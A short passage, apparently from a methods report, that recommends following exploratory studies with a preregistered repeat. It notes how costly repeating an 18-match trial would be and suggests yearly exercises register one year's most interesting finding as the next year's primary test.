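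Where new data can be collected, they suggested following an exploratory study with a preregistered repeat. In one of their examples, a group of psychologists found a large, significant effect and repeated the experiment before publishing. The repeat had over 99% power by the psychologists' own estimate, but it gave a $p$-value of 0.59. A second 18-match trial would cost about \$147,000 at the earlier price of \$8,168 per match, which few assessors could justify just to confirm a first result. Organisers of yearly exercises can do this more cheaply by exploring one year's results freely and registering the most interesting finding as the primary test for the next.
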